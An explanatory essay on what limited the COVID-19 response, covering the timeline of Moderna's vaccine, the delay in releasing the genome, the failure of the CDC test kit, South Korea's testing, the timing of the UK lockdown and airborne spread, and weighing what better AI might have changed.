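# What limited the COVID-19 response: intelligence or institutions?

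## The question, the stages of a vaccine, and how to tell what was limiting

COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, spread from Wuhan, China, to the rest of the world in early 2020. Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome on 11 January. Within two days, Moderna, a Massachusetts biotechnology company, and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the design of a vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, authorized that vaccine on 18 December 2020, 342 days after the genome appeared. By early February 2021, reported deaths had reached about 449,000 in the United States and 2.2 million worldwide, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the federal vaccine program by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

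People now cite the gap between two days and eleven months as evidence in an argument about AI. Some want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as soon as possible because they think nothing weaker could protect humanity from an engineered plague. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) presents that case and rejects it, saying that AI speeds up biology in general and so brings forward the knowledge needed to make such a plague. One reader replied that developers could steer AI toward narrow jobs such as watching for biological hazards. Another thought the United States was less ready for a pandemic than before COVID-19, with public trust and health budgets both down.

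So there are at least three candidates for where to put effort: narrow AI, built for one kind of task; general AI, able to do most intellectual work, including planning and advising; and reform of institutions, meaning the rules, agencies, companies, incentives and public trust through which a society decides and acts. Moderna's eleven months bear on the choice. If they went mostly on things that no amount of cleverness could have shortened, an AI that designs vaccines faster is worth little, and trials, factories and rules deserve the money. If better knowledge or judgment would have removed most of them, the case for more capable AI is stronger. What matters is the limiting factor, the input whose increase would have improved the outcome most with everything else held as it was. (Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts a similar question in terms of the marginal returns to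 intelligence.)

### From genome to injection

A vaccine exposes the immune system to part of a pathogen, called an antigen, so that the body can recognize the pathogen later. Many older vaccines contain a dead or weakened virus, or a purified piece of one. An mRNA vaccine instead contains instructions for making the antigen. Cells ordinarily copy genes from DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), then use the copy to build a protein. Moderna's president told a House subcommittee that the company wrote an mRNA encoding the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, and wrapped it in tiny particles of fat to protect it on the way in (Hoge 2021, *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge*). The recipient's cells then make the spike, which cannot cause the disease by itself, and the immune system learns to attack it. The advantage for the manufacturer is that the process hardly changes from one vaccine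 to the next. *Moderna Charts Fast Track of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine to Clinical Trials* (Clinical OMICs, March 2020) reports that Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company used the same rooms, reactors and people for each.

Researchers test vaccines in people in three phases. In phase 1, they give rising doses to a few dozen healthy people, mainly to look for harm. In phase 2, they test doses on hundreds of people. In phase 3, they compare the vaccine with a placebo in thousands or tens of thousands of people to find out whether it prevents disease. Moderna's three trials had 45, 600 and about 30,000 participants.

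Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine lowers the rate of disease in the trial. In the final analysis that the FDA used, 11 of 14,134 vaccinated people fell ill (0.08%), against 185 of 14,073 on placebo (1.31%), which gives an efficacy of 94.1%. Nobody can set the date of such a result in advance because the trial is event-driven, meaning that researchers analyze the results once enough participants have caught the disease in their ordinary lives.

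The FDA used emergency use authorization for COVID-19 vaccines, a shorter process than full approval. The usual legal test for this authorization is that a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. FactCheck.org's *Why were the COVID-19 vaccines authorized on an emergency basis* notes that the agency asked for more from COVID-19 vaccines. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained* lists the additions, including phase 3 efficacy data and at least two months of safety follow-up after the last dose for half the vaccine recipients in the trial.

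Meanwhile, manufacturers have to make the doses. For Moderna's vaccine, this meant producing the mRNA in its fat particles in bulk, filling vials, and inspecting, testing and packing them. The company began before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, a practice known as at-risk manufacturing, and the federal government carried much of the financial risk. Authorization allowed shipping to start. CIDRAP's *FDA authorizes Moderna COVID vaccine for emergency use* reported that officials expected to send 5.9 million doses to the states in the following week, and by the end of December Moderna had delivered 17.8 million. At two doses each, that was enough for 8.9 million people in a country of about 330 million, so vaccinating the population took much longer than the 342 days it took to get an authorized vaccine.

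### The 342 days

*Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (Watson, 2020), a set of slides from a Moderna consultant, lists the early stages as taking 2, 42 and 21 days. The lengths of the later stages follow from the dates when the NIH announced the first efficacy result and the FDA authorized the vaccine.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
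| Making, testing and releasing the first batch | 13 January to 24 February | 42 | 12.3% |
| Release to first injection | 24 February to 16 March | 21 | 6.1% |
| First injection to first efficacy result | 16 March to 16 November | 245 | 71.6% |
| Efficacy result to authorization | 16 November to 18 December | 32 | 9.4% |
| Total | 11 January to 18 December | 342 | 100% |

Suppose one stage takes up a share *p* of the total time *T*, and it becomes *s* times faster while the other stages stay the same. The new total is *T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*). For design, *p* is 0.006, so designing the vaccine instantly would cut the total only from 342 days to 340. For the trial period, *p* is 0.716, so doubling its speed would cut the total to about 220 days, saving four months and moving authorization to the middle of August. If every stage except the trials had taken no time, the vaccine would still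 have needed 245 days.

However, halving the trial period, for a total of 220 days, would have been difficult. The statistician Witold Więcek, writing in the magazine Asterisk, cites an estimate by the vaccine funder CEPI that the existing system would have needed at least 250 to 300 days. Reaching 220 days would have required testing vaccines differently, not just running the usual tests faster.

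The longest stage took 245 days, and 133 of them passed before the first injection in the large phase 3 trial, the one that could measure efficacy. That trial began on 27 July (NIH, 2020) and accounts for the other 112 days.

### Why the shares can mislead

The table lists the stages in sequence, but in 2020 some of them overlapped. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reports that production of the first batch began within five days of the genome's release, alongside the animal tests. Phase 3 started while phase 2 was still under way. Two manufacturers told GAO that companies normally prefer to take these steps one after another, partly because each step costs more than the last and stopping after an early failure saves the cost of the later ones.

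When stages overlap, shortening one may save little time because another was nearly as slow. In May, Moderna signed its agreement with Lonza, the contractor that would make much of the bulk vaccine. Watson's slides from that month list July for the first batches from Lonza's American plant. Moderna added Catalent, which filled the vials, in June. If the vaccine had been authorized in mid-August, far fewer doses would probably have been ready than in December. Authorization four months earlier would still have been worth a great deal, but it would not have moved the whole vaccination campaign forward by four months unless the factories had started earlier too.

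The other problem is that knowledge gained in one place can save time in another. Corbett and colleagues note that preparing a protein vaccine for human trials typically takes more than a year, while a vaccine made of genetic material takes weeks. Moderna could make its first batch in 42 days because it had worked on the method for a decade and had made over 100 batches for human trials in the previous two years. That research isn't in the table, but without it the second row might have been 400 days. Earlier research also explains why the design took only two days, since researchers had already worked out the method on related coronaviruses. Specifying a worse antigen would have taken no longer, but discovering the mistake would have taken months of trials.

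How long trials take depends on what biologists know. Manufacturers regularly update influenza vaccines without new trials on tens of thousands of people, because researchers know which immune response goes with protection and can measure it in a small group. Nobody had firmly established such a measurement, called a correlate of protection, for SARS-CoV-2 in 2020, Więcek writes. With one, some of the 245 days might have been unnecessary. The trials were slow partly because of this gap in the science, so the table does not show that the science was fast.

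### What caused the waiting

Some delays have physical or biological causes. Moderna's vaccine needs two doses about a month apart, and antibodies take weeks to build up. A sterility test has to give any microbes time to grow. A trial has to wait for participants to catch the virus through ordinary exposure.

Other delays come from missing knowledge. In March 2020 nobody knew whether the vaccine would protect people, what dose was right, or how strong an immune response was needed. The trials mostly served to answer these questions, which took time.

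The remaining delay arises when the means exist but people lack the permission, incentive or organization to use them. In the summer of 2020 Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, encouraged companies to offer their vaccines to people at high risk through compassionate use, which lets patients with a doctor's support get unapproved drugs. According to Więcek, no company did so. One factory told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week before the pandemic.

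Delays often have more than one cause. The two months of safety follow-up, for example, can be blamed on biology, regulation or ignorance. Follow-up of that length can't be sped up, but the companies had to wait only because the FDA asked for it, and the FDA asked because nobody yet knew what side effects might appear. One can choose among these explanations by asking which cause somebody could have changed at the time, and what they would have had to give up to do it.

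The wait for infections is also partly biological and partly a matter of money and staff. If a trial needs *E* cases, has *N* participants, and each participant has a chance *r* of falling ill in a given week, the wait is roughly *E*/(*N* × *r*) weeks. Doubling the number of participants therefore halves the wait. But Więcek adds that the COVID-19 trials took months to recruit the people they had, and extra participants do not shorten the safety follow-up.

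### What more intelligence could have meant

People who say that intelligence was or was not the bottleneck often mean different things by "intelligence". Many mean faster vaccine design, which AI plainly can help with. Gavi, the alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, reported in June 2026 that a vaccine designed entirely by AI had reached human testing (*World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained*, 2026). In Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?* (2026), the vaccinologist Jonathan Heeney describes software that searches the genetic sequences of many related viruses for shared features and proposes antigens that combine them. His team still makes the best 10 to 20 candidates and tests each one in the laboratory. In a case like Moderna's, faster design would save at most two days. A design that covers viruses that have not yet appeared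 would be more valuable, because work on it can begin before an outbreak.

A more ambitious meaning is prediction good enough to shorten testing. For example, a model might predict from a few dozen blood samples how well a vaccine would protect an eighty-year-old and how often it would harm one. Such a model could shorten the 245 days, but it would need data that nobody had in early 2020. Regulators would also have to trust its predictions, so saving time would still depend on an institution.

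Another possible contribution is better advice and organization, which general AI in particular might supply. A large trial involves forecasting where infections will rise, negotiating insurance, recruiting tens of thousands of people and reporting their adverse events almost in real time. Much of this is intellectual work, and so is noticing in February that vial-filling capacity will run short the next winter. An AI that did this work well might have saved weeks in several stages at once. Because advice saves time only if people act on it, the time saved is much harder to estimate than it is for design.

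### Did they not know, or not act?

For each delay in 2020 and 2021, the question is whether the people in charge did not know what to do, or knew and did not act. If they lacked a fact or a plan that a better mind could have worked out from the evidence available at the time, more intelligence would have helped. If they already had the proposal but rejected it, or lacked the authority or money to carry it out, institutions were at fault. Sometimes they knew what to do and did it at once, but still had to wait.

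Hindsight makes this test easy to misuse, because the vaccine that later worked was only a candidate in the spring of 2020. Więcek thinks it reasonable to assume that a vaccine has a more than even chance of failing at each phase of testing, which leaves less than one chance in eight of passing all three. In the month of the first injection, Bancel said that his most optimistic scenario was a vaccine in 2021, and that it "would require 20 different things to work." An official who held back in April lacked knowledge as well as nerve. By the autumn, early trials had produced antibody results, so ignorance is a weaker explanation for the same hesitation. The limiting factor can therefore change from month to month within a single case.

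Intelligence could still have been a limiting factor even if officials knew what was happening and did not act. A better adviser might have found an argument that persuaded them, or a plan that needed fewer people's approval. But anyone who makes that claim needs to support it with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had one thing been different. They have to specify who would have received the advice, what those people had the power to do, and why they would have listened to this adviser after ignoring the others.

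## The first ten weeks: the genome, the tests and the early decisions

Before there was a vaccine to test, governments had to notice the new virus, find out who was carrying it and decide what to close. They succeeded or failed at most of this between late December 2019 and mid-March 2020. None of it needed a new invention. Laboratories could already sequence a virus in days, the kind of test they needed was routine, and people have kept the sick apart for centuries. So if intelligence limited the response in these weeks, the kind people lacked was foresight or judgment.

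### The genome that laboratories could not publish

By 27 December Vision Medicals, a commercial laboratory in China, had pieced together most of the genome and seen that it closely resembled SARS, the coronavirus that caused a deadly outbreak in 2003. The company alerted officials in Wuhan, who a few days later circulated internal notices about an unusual pneumonia. By 2 January Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the full sequence. By 5 January two more government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had it too. These dates come from *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews, internal documents and recordings of meetings at the World Health Organization (WHO).

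Laboratories could not freely publish the genome because the National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, had told them in a confidential notice not to publish anything about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown pathogen, and to get consistent results by having four state laboratories identify it at the same time. The AP attributed the delay to tight control of information and competition within the public health system. The official reasons are not absurd, but they don't explain why a finished sequence had to stay secret, since sharing it would not expose anyone to the virus. A later AP investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that health officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus as early as 6 January. Zhang published his sequence on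 11 January, and the state laboratories published theirs the next day.

The delay was nine days, counting from 2 January. Moderna and the NIH then took less than a quarter of that time to design their vaccine. If the sequence had come out on 2 January and every later step had taken as long as it did, the FDA would have authorized that vaccine on 9 December. Scientists elsewhere lost time too. In Bangkok, a team that found a new coronavirus in a traveler from Wuhan had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

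Officials also withheld information that mattered more than the sequence. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat, and the city's health commission reported no new cases for much of early January. China's disease control agency raised its emergency level to the second highest but had no authority to warn the public. The Associated Press collection *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021) describes Chinese officials ordering preparations in mid-January while playing the virus down in public. They did not warn that it spread between people until 20 January. Chinese figures compiled later show that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January.

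A better forecaster would probably have added little. Automated alert systems had picked up the Wuhan cluster by the end of December, and Zhang had told the Commission that the virus was probably infectious. A forecast of how much the pandemic would harm China itself might have influenced its leaders, but in the first week of January nobody had the data to make one credible. Local officials who raised the alarm also took a personal risk, whether or not they were right.

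### How a PCR test works

Once the sequence was public, any well-equipped laboratory could design a test. The standard method is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. The coronavirus carries its genes as RNA, so an enzyme first converts them into DNA. The laboratory adds primers, short pieces of DNA that stick to the ends of the chosen stretch and mark where copying begins. Each round of heating and cooling roughly doubles the number of copies, so 40 rounds could in principle turn one molecule into about a trillion (2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12).

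To make the copies visible, the laboratory adds a probe, another short piece of DNA, which binds between the primers. The probe carries a dye and a second molecule that keeps the dye dark. When the copying enzyme reaches the probe, it cuts the probe apart and the freed dye glows. The machine records the round in which the glow crosses a threshold, which comes early if the sample contains a lot of virus. Wells that contain only water should stay dark. If they glow, the laboratory can't trust a positive result from a patient and has to stop.

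### The American test kit

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) traditionally makes the first test for a new disease and sends it to state and local public health laboratories. Its coronavirus kit tested for three stretches of one viral gene, labeled N1, N2 and N3. N1 and N2 matched only the new virus, while N3 also matched related coronaviruses, to guard against mutations. Under the kit's instructions, a sample that tested positive for only one or two of the three was inconclusive.

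The CDC gave the job of developing its test kit to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000, according to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. On 15 January the lead scientist told managers that the work would take about 20 more people, but the team got only about 13, some of them part-time. The team also needed synthetic viral material to check the kit against, and outside manufacturers could not start making it for at least two weeks. So the team pressed another CDC laboratory, which was already making the kit's primers and probes, to make the viral material too. That laboratory normally avoided making both at once, because a trace of the viral material in the primers or probes can make a clean sample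 test positive.

The FDA authorized the kit on 4 February, one day after receiving the complete application. The CDC began shipping it the next day, before finishing its own quality checks. On 10 February it told the FDA that ten laboratories had reported trouble with N3. Two days later the number was 26, and by 15 February some laboratories were having trouble with N1 as well.

To find out why, CDC scientists later ran the original kit on wells of plain water, and N3 glowed in 97% of them (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*). One end of the N3 probe matched one end of an N3 primer, so the two stuck together and the enzyme copied them, which released the dye with no virus present. This design flaw appeared in N3 sets from all three sources they tested, but in the other two, including the material the CDC had used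 to validate the kit, it affected only 0.5 to 2% of wells. N1 glowed in 2% of wells because of contamination. The stray DNA had four distinctive letters that matched a synthetic template the CDC had made at about the same time.

Of these failures, the N3 flaw is the one a cleverer designer might have caught. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary design software predicts the pairing, though the validation material produced so few false signals that the prediction might not have alarmed anyone. The contamination came from a shortage of laboratory space. The other problems came from disorganization. Staff worked from about four versions of the quality control procedures, kept in two incompatible document systems, and the CDC itself said that using the wrong version helped the fault get through.

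General AI might have helped here. The lead scientist had asked for people experienced in project management, regulatory affairs, quality assurance and information management, and much of the work in those fields is desk work. But the CDC already employed people who could do this work, mainly in its influenza division, and did not reassign enough of them.

The kit also did not need N3. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*, a CDC study of the test, compared results for 2,437 specimens with and without N3 and found that every positive and negative result matched. The FDA let laboratories drop the component on 26 February, 16 days after receiving the first complaints, and the CDC had distributed a corrected kit by 28 February. Other designs were also available. *Comparative Performance of SARS-CoV-2 Detection Assays Using Seven Different Primer-Probe Sets* found that a design published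 by German researchers in January detected all ten positive samples from Washington State, while N3 missed one.

### Why other laboratories did not fill the gap

American hospital and university laboratories often use tests they developed themselves, and the FDA had usually let them do so without its authorization. On 4 February, the health secretary declared that the emergency justified special authorizations for tests. The declaration was meant to speed up testing, but it also meant that laboratories needed an authorization to use their own coronavirus tests. This added a step for some of the laboratories best placed to do the testing.

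For the next 25 days the CDC's test was the only one authorized in the country. A second audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), reports that FDA officials assumed dozens of public health laboratories were running the CDC's kit, because they dealt with test developers and had little contact with the laboratories that used the tests. They learned from the press that this was wrong. On 21 February the CDC told them that only seven public health laboratories were using the kit, but assured them that these and its own laboratory in Atlanta met the country's needs. Three days later the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA commissioner to let some of its members use their own tests. On 29 February the FDA relaxed its rule, allowing qualified laboratories to start testing as soon as they had validated their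 test and notified the agency, and to apply for authorization within 15 business days.

An official could have phoned the laboratories and learned in an afternoon that the test kits weren't working, without needing a model of the epidemic.

Laboratories also faced obstacles other than the rule. They needed samples of the virus to validate a test, and most developers had little access to any until the middle or end of March. Of 226 developers who had tried to get validation material, 173 told the inspector general that it was at least somewhat challenging. Many laboratories did not know that they could apply for an authorization. In the first week after the change, only seven notified the FDA that they would begin testing. The number reached 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. If the FDA had never required the extra step, only a handful more laboratories might have begun testing in early February.

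A few tests could have been enough to show that the virus was spreading undetected. In Seattle, researchers running a flu study began testing their swabs for the coronavirus without approval on 25 February, and soon found an infected teenager who had not traveled.

Loosening the rules also had drawbacks. On 16 March the FDA let developers sell antibody tests, which detect past infection, without any authorization. By the end of April 164 commercially made antibody tests were on sale, some of them so poor that the agency had to step in. The inspector general concluded that the FDA gained speed but lost some quality, which is fair. But the FDA limited the February change to laboratories qualified for complex work, and the alternative was almost no testing.

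### South Korea had changed its law

South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January, the same day as the United States. It had been through a similar failure in 2015, when it struggled to test for MERS, another coronavirus. A returning traveler brought the virus into the country, and the outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterwards the legislature changed the law so that regulators could quickly authorize unapproved tests in an emergency, including tests from private companies.

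On 27 January 2020, South Korean health officials called more than twenty companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station, asked them for a test and promised quick approval. They authorized the first company's kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's test.

| | South Korea | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| First authorized test | 4 February (a private company's) | 4 February (the CDC's) |
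| Next developer's test authorized | 12 February | 29 February |
| Tested by about 17 March | about 290,000 people | about 60,000 tests |
| Per 1,000 inhabitants | about 5.6 | about 0.2 |

South Korea had done about thirty times as much testing per head as the United States. Some of the difference reflects need, because a large outbreak around a church in Daegu had forced South Korea to test on a huge scale from late February. The American shortage also outlasted the kit problem. By the third week of March, the CDC's contractors had released over ten million tests, far more than laboratories had run, but laboratories were short of other supplies.

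Still, South Korea and the United States started from the same position and worked from the same public sequence. South Korea had companies that were allowed to compete and officials who had recently seen what happens without tests. Its forecasts and molecular biology were no better than those of the United States. Because the Korean example was public, an adviser could have recommended the same reform to Congress at any time after 2015, but Congress would have had to care about a disease that had barely affected the United States.

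### The timing of the British lockdown

In Britain the argument is about when the government should have ordered the first lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry led by Baroness Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decision-making in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". By 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times more cases than earlier estimated, and that merely slowing the spread would risk overwhelming the hospitals. The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March, and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. She also thought that it might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory restrictions had come sooner.

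The virus was spreading so fast that a week made a large difference. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7 in a week.

Ministers did lack information, partly because it reached them slowly. On 11 February, Ferguson's group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die. The official modeling committee did not report such estimates until after 1 March because, Ferguson said, it and the government's main scientific advisory group wanted comparable figures from several independent teams. Graham Medley, another modeler, told the Inquiry that scientists had warned in February that the health service could be overwhelmed. openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'*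 reported that he also said the government had not told the modelers about its policies. Britain also did so few tests that nobody could tell how far the virus had spread.

AI might have produced several competing analyses in a day instead of three weeks, but a committee that wanted independent confirmation could reasonably have refused to count five runs of one system as five teams.

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a fall of 48%. The percentage came from modeling by Ferguson's group. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, objected to how the Inquiry had presented the figure. The executive summary said that modeling "has established" it, which overstates what any model can do. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson that the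 model assumed both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March came a week earlier. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive, but he stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

The regulator's second point matters more than Connah allowed. In the scenario that saves 23,000 lives, the government announces voluntary measures on 9 March, four days before the true scale of the epidemic became clear. So the estimated 23,000 deaths reflect missing information as well as hesitation, and better surveillance or forecasting could have prevented some of them. It is easier to blame the government for the week from 16 to 23 March, because by then it had the information.

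Other critics doubt the 23,000 figure itself. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's argument that the Inquiry presented speculative modeling as historical fact. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that official statistics tended to overplay the risk from the virus and underplay the risks of the measures against it. Their 2025 slides of the same title note that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, about a week earlier than policymakers expected. People who died had typically caught the virus about three weeks before, so infections probably peaked around 20 March, before the lockdown order. If that is right, the voluntary measures and people's own caution were already bringing infections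 down, and issuing the order earlier without changing anything else would have saved fewer than 23,000 lives. This does not weaken the case for starting the voluntary measures sooner.

### The slow acceptance of airborne spread

Official bodies were wrong about how the virus spread. In early 2020 they told people that it traveled mainly in droplets, which fall to the ground within a meter or two, and on contaminated hands and surfaces. Washing hands and keeping a distance make sense against that kind of spread. But the virus also hangs in the air in much smaller particles, so ventilation matters a great deal, and nurses need close-fitting respirators instead of loose surgical masks.

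On 28 March 2020 the WHO said publicly that COVID-19 was not airborne. There was already evidence against this. On 10 March an infected person had attended a choir practice in Washington State, and 52 of the other 60 people there probably caught the virus, which is hard to explain by droplets and shared surfaces alone. In July, 239 scientists backed a public appeal for health authorities to recognize airborne spread. The WHO then accepted that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but its main public advice did not clearly describe airborne spread until the spring of 2021.

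The UK Inquiry found the same error in British hospitals. Its March 2026 report on healthcare concludes that the first infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed spread by contact and did not properly consider airborne spread (the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*). The Inquiry's report on testing and contact tracing was scheduled for autumn 2026 (Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*). Witnesses at the hearings for that report said that spread by people without symptoms was also not taken seriously enough (Garden Court North Chambers' *Module 7 hears asymptomatic spread of Covid not taken seriously enough*, 2025).

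In February 2020 the evidence for airborne spread was thin, and an honest expert could have leaned either way. By July the evidence was much stronger, and the larger obstacle was that infection-control committees demanded firm proof of airborne spread while accepting droplets as the default. Healthcare workers' campaigners, quoted in BOHS's *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*, go further, saying that most of the world already knew. The shortage of respirators probably added to the committees' reluctance, since admitting that staff needed them meant admitting that hospitals did not have enough. The Inquiry recommends broadening the membership of the body that writes the guidance, and treating every plausible route of spread as possible until there is enough evidence to exclude it. The second recommendation would have led to better guidance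 in February 2020, even with what was then known about the virus.

A capable AI adviser could probably have helped more with this failure than with any other in these weeks. Experts in the physics of small particles and experts in infection control seldom read each other's work, and a system trained on both fields could have set out the case for airborne spread by March. The WHO might well have ignored that case, as it resisted the 239 scientists, but schools and employers could have opened their windows without its permission. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that such advisers would have prevented failures like these generally, though it is hard to believe that they would have prevented the Chinese gag order.

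## Designing Moderna's vaccine in two days

Vaccine researchers at the NIH had very little left to work out about how to design a vaccine, while governments were still assessing how serious the outbreak was. Barney Graham, deputy director of the NIH's Vaccine Research Center, woke on Saturday 11 January to find the virus's genome online, according to the Associated Press' *Years of research laid groundwork for speedy COVID-19 shots*. By Monday, he, his colleague Kizzmekia Corbett and their collaborators at Moderna and the University of Texas at Austin had picked a protein, decided whether to alter it, and written it out as mRNA.

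### The spike and its two prolines

Choosing the spike protein was easy, because spikes cover the surface of a coronavirus and most of the antibodies that stop it from infecting cells bind to them. But an exact copy of the spike is a risky antigen because the spike changes shape. Before infection it is folded up. Once it attaches to a cell, it springs open and pulls the virus and the cell together until their membranes merge. A spike can also spring open with no cell nearby, and a vaccine full of opened spikes would train the immune system to attack a shape that appears too late for antibodies to stop the infection.

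The spike is a chain of 1,273 amino acids, and the researchers changed two of them, at positions 986 and 987, to proline. In the loaded spike, the chain makes a turn at this point, between two helices. When the spike springs open, the turn straightens and the helices join into one long helix. Proline is unusually rigid and fits badly into a helix, so it holds the turn in place and keeps the spike loaded. Biologists call this change 2P. Corbett and colleagues report making it on a computer within 24 hours of the genome's release, with no experiment to check that it would work on the new virus. They also kept the section that anchors the spike in a membrane, so that the recipient's cells would display the spike on their surface rather than release it.

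Moderna then had to choose an RNA sequence to encode the spike. Three letters of RNA specify one amino acid, and most amino acids have several possible triplets, so an astronomical number of sequences encode the same spike. The choice affects how much protein a cell makes. Moderna used an optimized sequence and added the stretches at either end that help cells read the RNA and keep it from decaying too soon. None of this design work required a sample of the virus.

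The design was good, though not the best possible. McLellan's group later added four more prolines and got a much more stable spike, which they named HexaPro. *Proscan* (2024) recounts that the group worked from the three-dimensional structure of the new spike. Nobody had that structure on 13 January, so a cleverer designer would have had to predict it.

### What the researchers already knew

Before COVID-19, the fastest vaccine on record was for mumps, which took four years, from a virus sample in 1963 to approval in 1967 (Simons Foundation, *Scabs and Failure*, 2021). The research behind Moderna's vaccine took longer, but most of it was done before the outbreak began.

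The work behind the design began with respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which can kill infants. In 1966 researchers tested an RSV vaccine that made the disease worse in children who later caught the virus, and two infants died. NIH's *That Record-Breaking Sprint to Create a COVID-19 Vaccine* describes two faults that Graham eventually found in the vaccine. It provoked an allergy-like reaction, and inactivating the virus had changed the shape of its fusion protein, which does the same job as the coronavirus spike. The children's antibodies bound to the virus without blocking it.

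Jason McLellan joined the Vaccine Research Center in 2008 to work on HIV. In *They spent 12 years solving a puzzle*, Kramer (2020) writes that McLellan ended up near Graham only because the HIV laboratory, two floors up, was too crowded. McLellan used X-rays to determine the shape of the RSV protein before infection, which nobody had seen, and then looked for ways to keep the protein in that shape.

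Finding one took a lot of trial and error. McLellan, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Structure-Based Design of a Fusion Glycoprotein Vaccine for Respiratory Syncytial Virus*, built more than 100 variants of the protein. Only 15 still bound an antibody that recognizes the loaded shape, six still did after a week in the refrigerator, and the team could purify three in a uniform form. One successful change tied together two amino acids that sit 4.4 ångströms apart in the loaded protein and 124 ångströms apart in the sprung one (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). The best combination of changes gave mice about eight times as much virus-blocking activity as the sprung protein did, and about 40 times the level that protects against RSV.

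Graham and McLellan then moved to coronaviruses, which had caused the SARS and MERS outbreaks and whose spikes nobody had yet mapped. They got stuck on MERS. Around 2015, a member of Graham's laboratory returned from Saudi Arabia with a respiratory infection that everyone took for MERS. It turned out to be HKU1, a coronavirus that causes colds and needs fewer safety precautions. With Andrew Ward's laboratory at Scripps Research, they froze HKU1 spikes in thin ice and imaged them with an electron microscope. McLellan and his colleague Nianshuang Wang used that structure to make educated guesses about how to stabilize the MERS spike, and found that two prolines stabilized it.

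*Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen* (Pallesen et al., 2017) reports that cells produced far more of the stabilized MERS spike than of the unmodified one, and that the stabilized spike raised potent antibody responses. The 2019 review *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus* adds that these antibodies blocked the virus more strongly and broadly than those raised by the unmodified spike. The same two changes also worked on the spikes of SARS and HKU1, so by January 2020 the researchers had good reason to expect the changes to work on a fourth coronavirus.

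They had also tried the MERS spike as an mRNA vaccine, which settled several of the choices they would face in January. In mice, mRNA for the stabilized spike worked better than mRNA for the unmodified one, and an anchored spike worked better than a released one. Corbett and colleagues then vaccinated mice engineered to be susceptible to MERS and gave them a lethal dose of the virus. The vaccine protected them, and higher doses of the vaccine protected them better. Mice that got too little vaccine lost some weight and recovered, with no sign of the worsened disease that had killed the children in the RSV trial.

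The mRNA itself had been a problem for decades, because cells respond to foreign RNA with inflammation, as they would to an infection, and bare RNA quickly falls apart. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *It took a weekend to design a COVID-19 vaccine* gives much of the credit for solving this to Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania. In 2005 they showed that slightly altering some of RNA's building blocks, called nucleosides, prevents much of the inflammation. Moderna's vaccine uses an altered version of one of the four nucleosides, uridine, throughout. *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms* (2020) lists the four usual ingredients of the fat particles that protect the mRNA: a positively charged lipid, cholesterol, a helper lipid and polyethylene glycol. The charged lipid binds to the RNA because RNA carries a negative charge.

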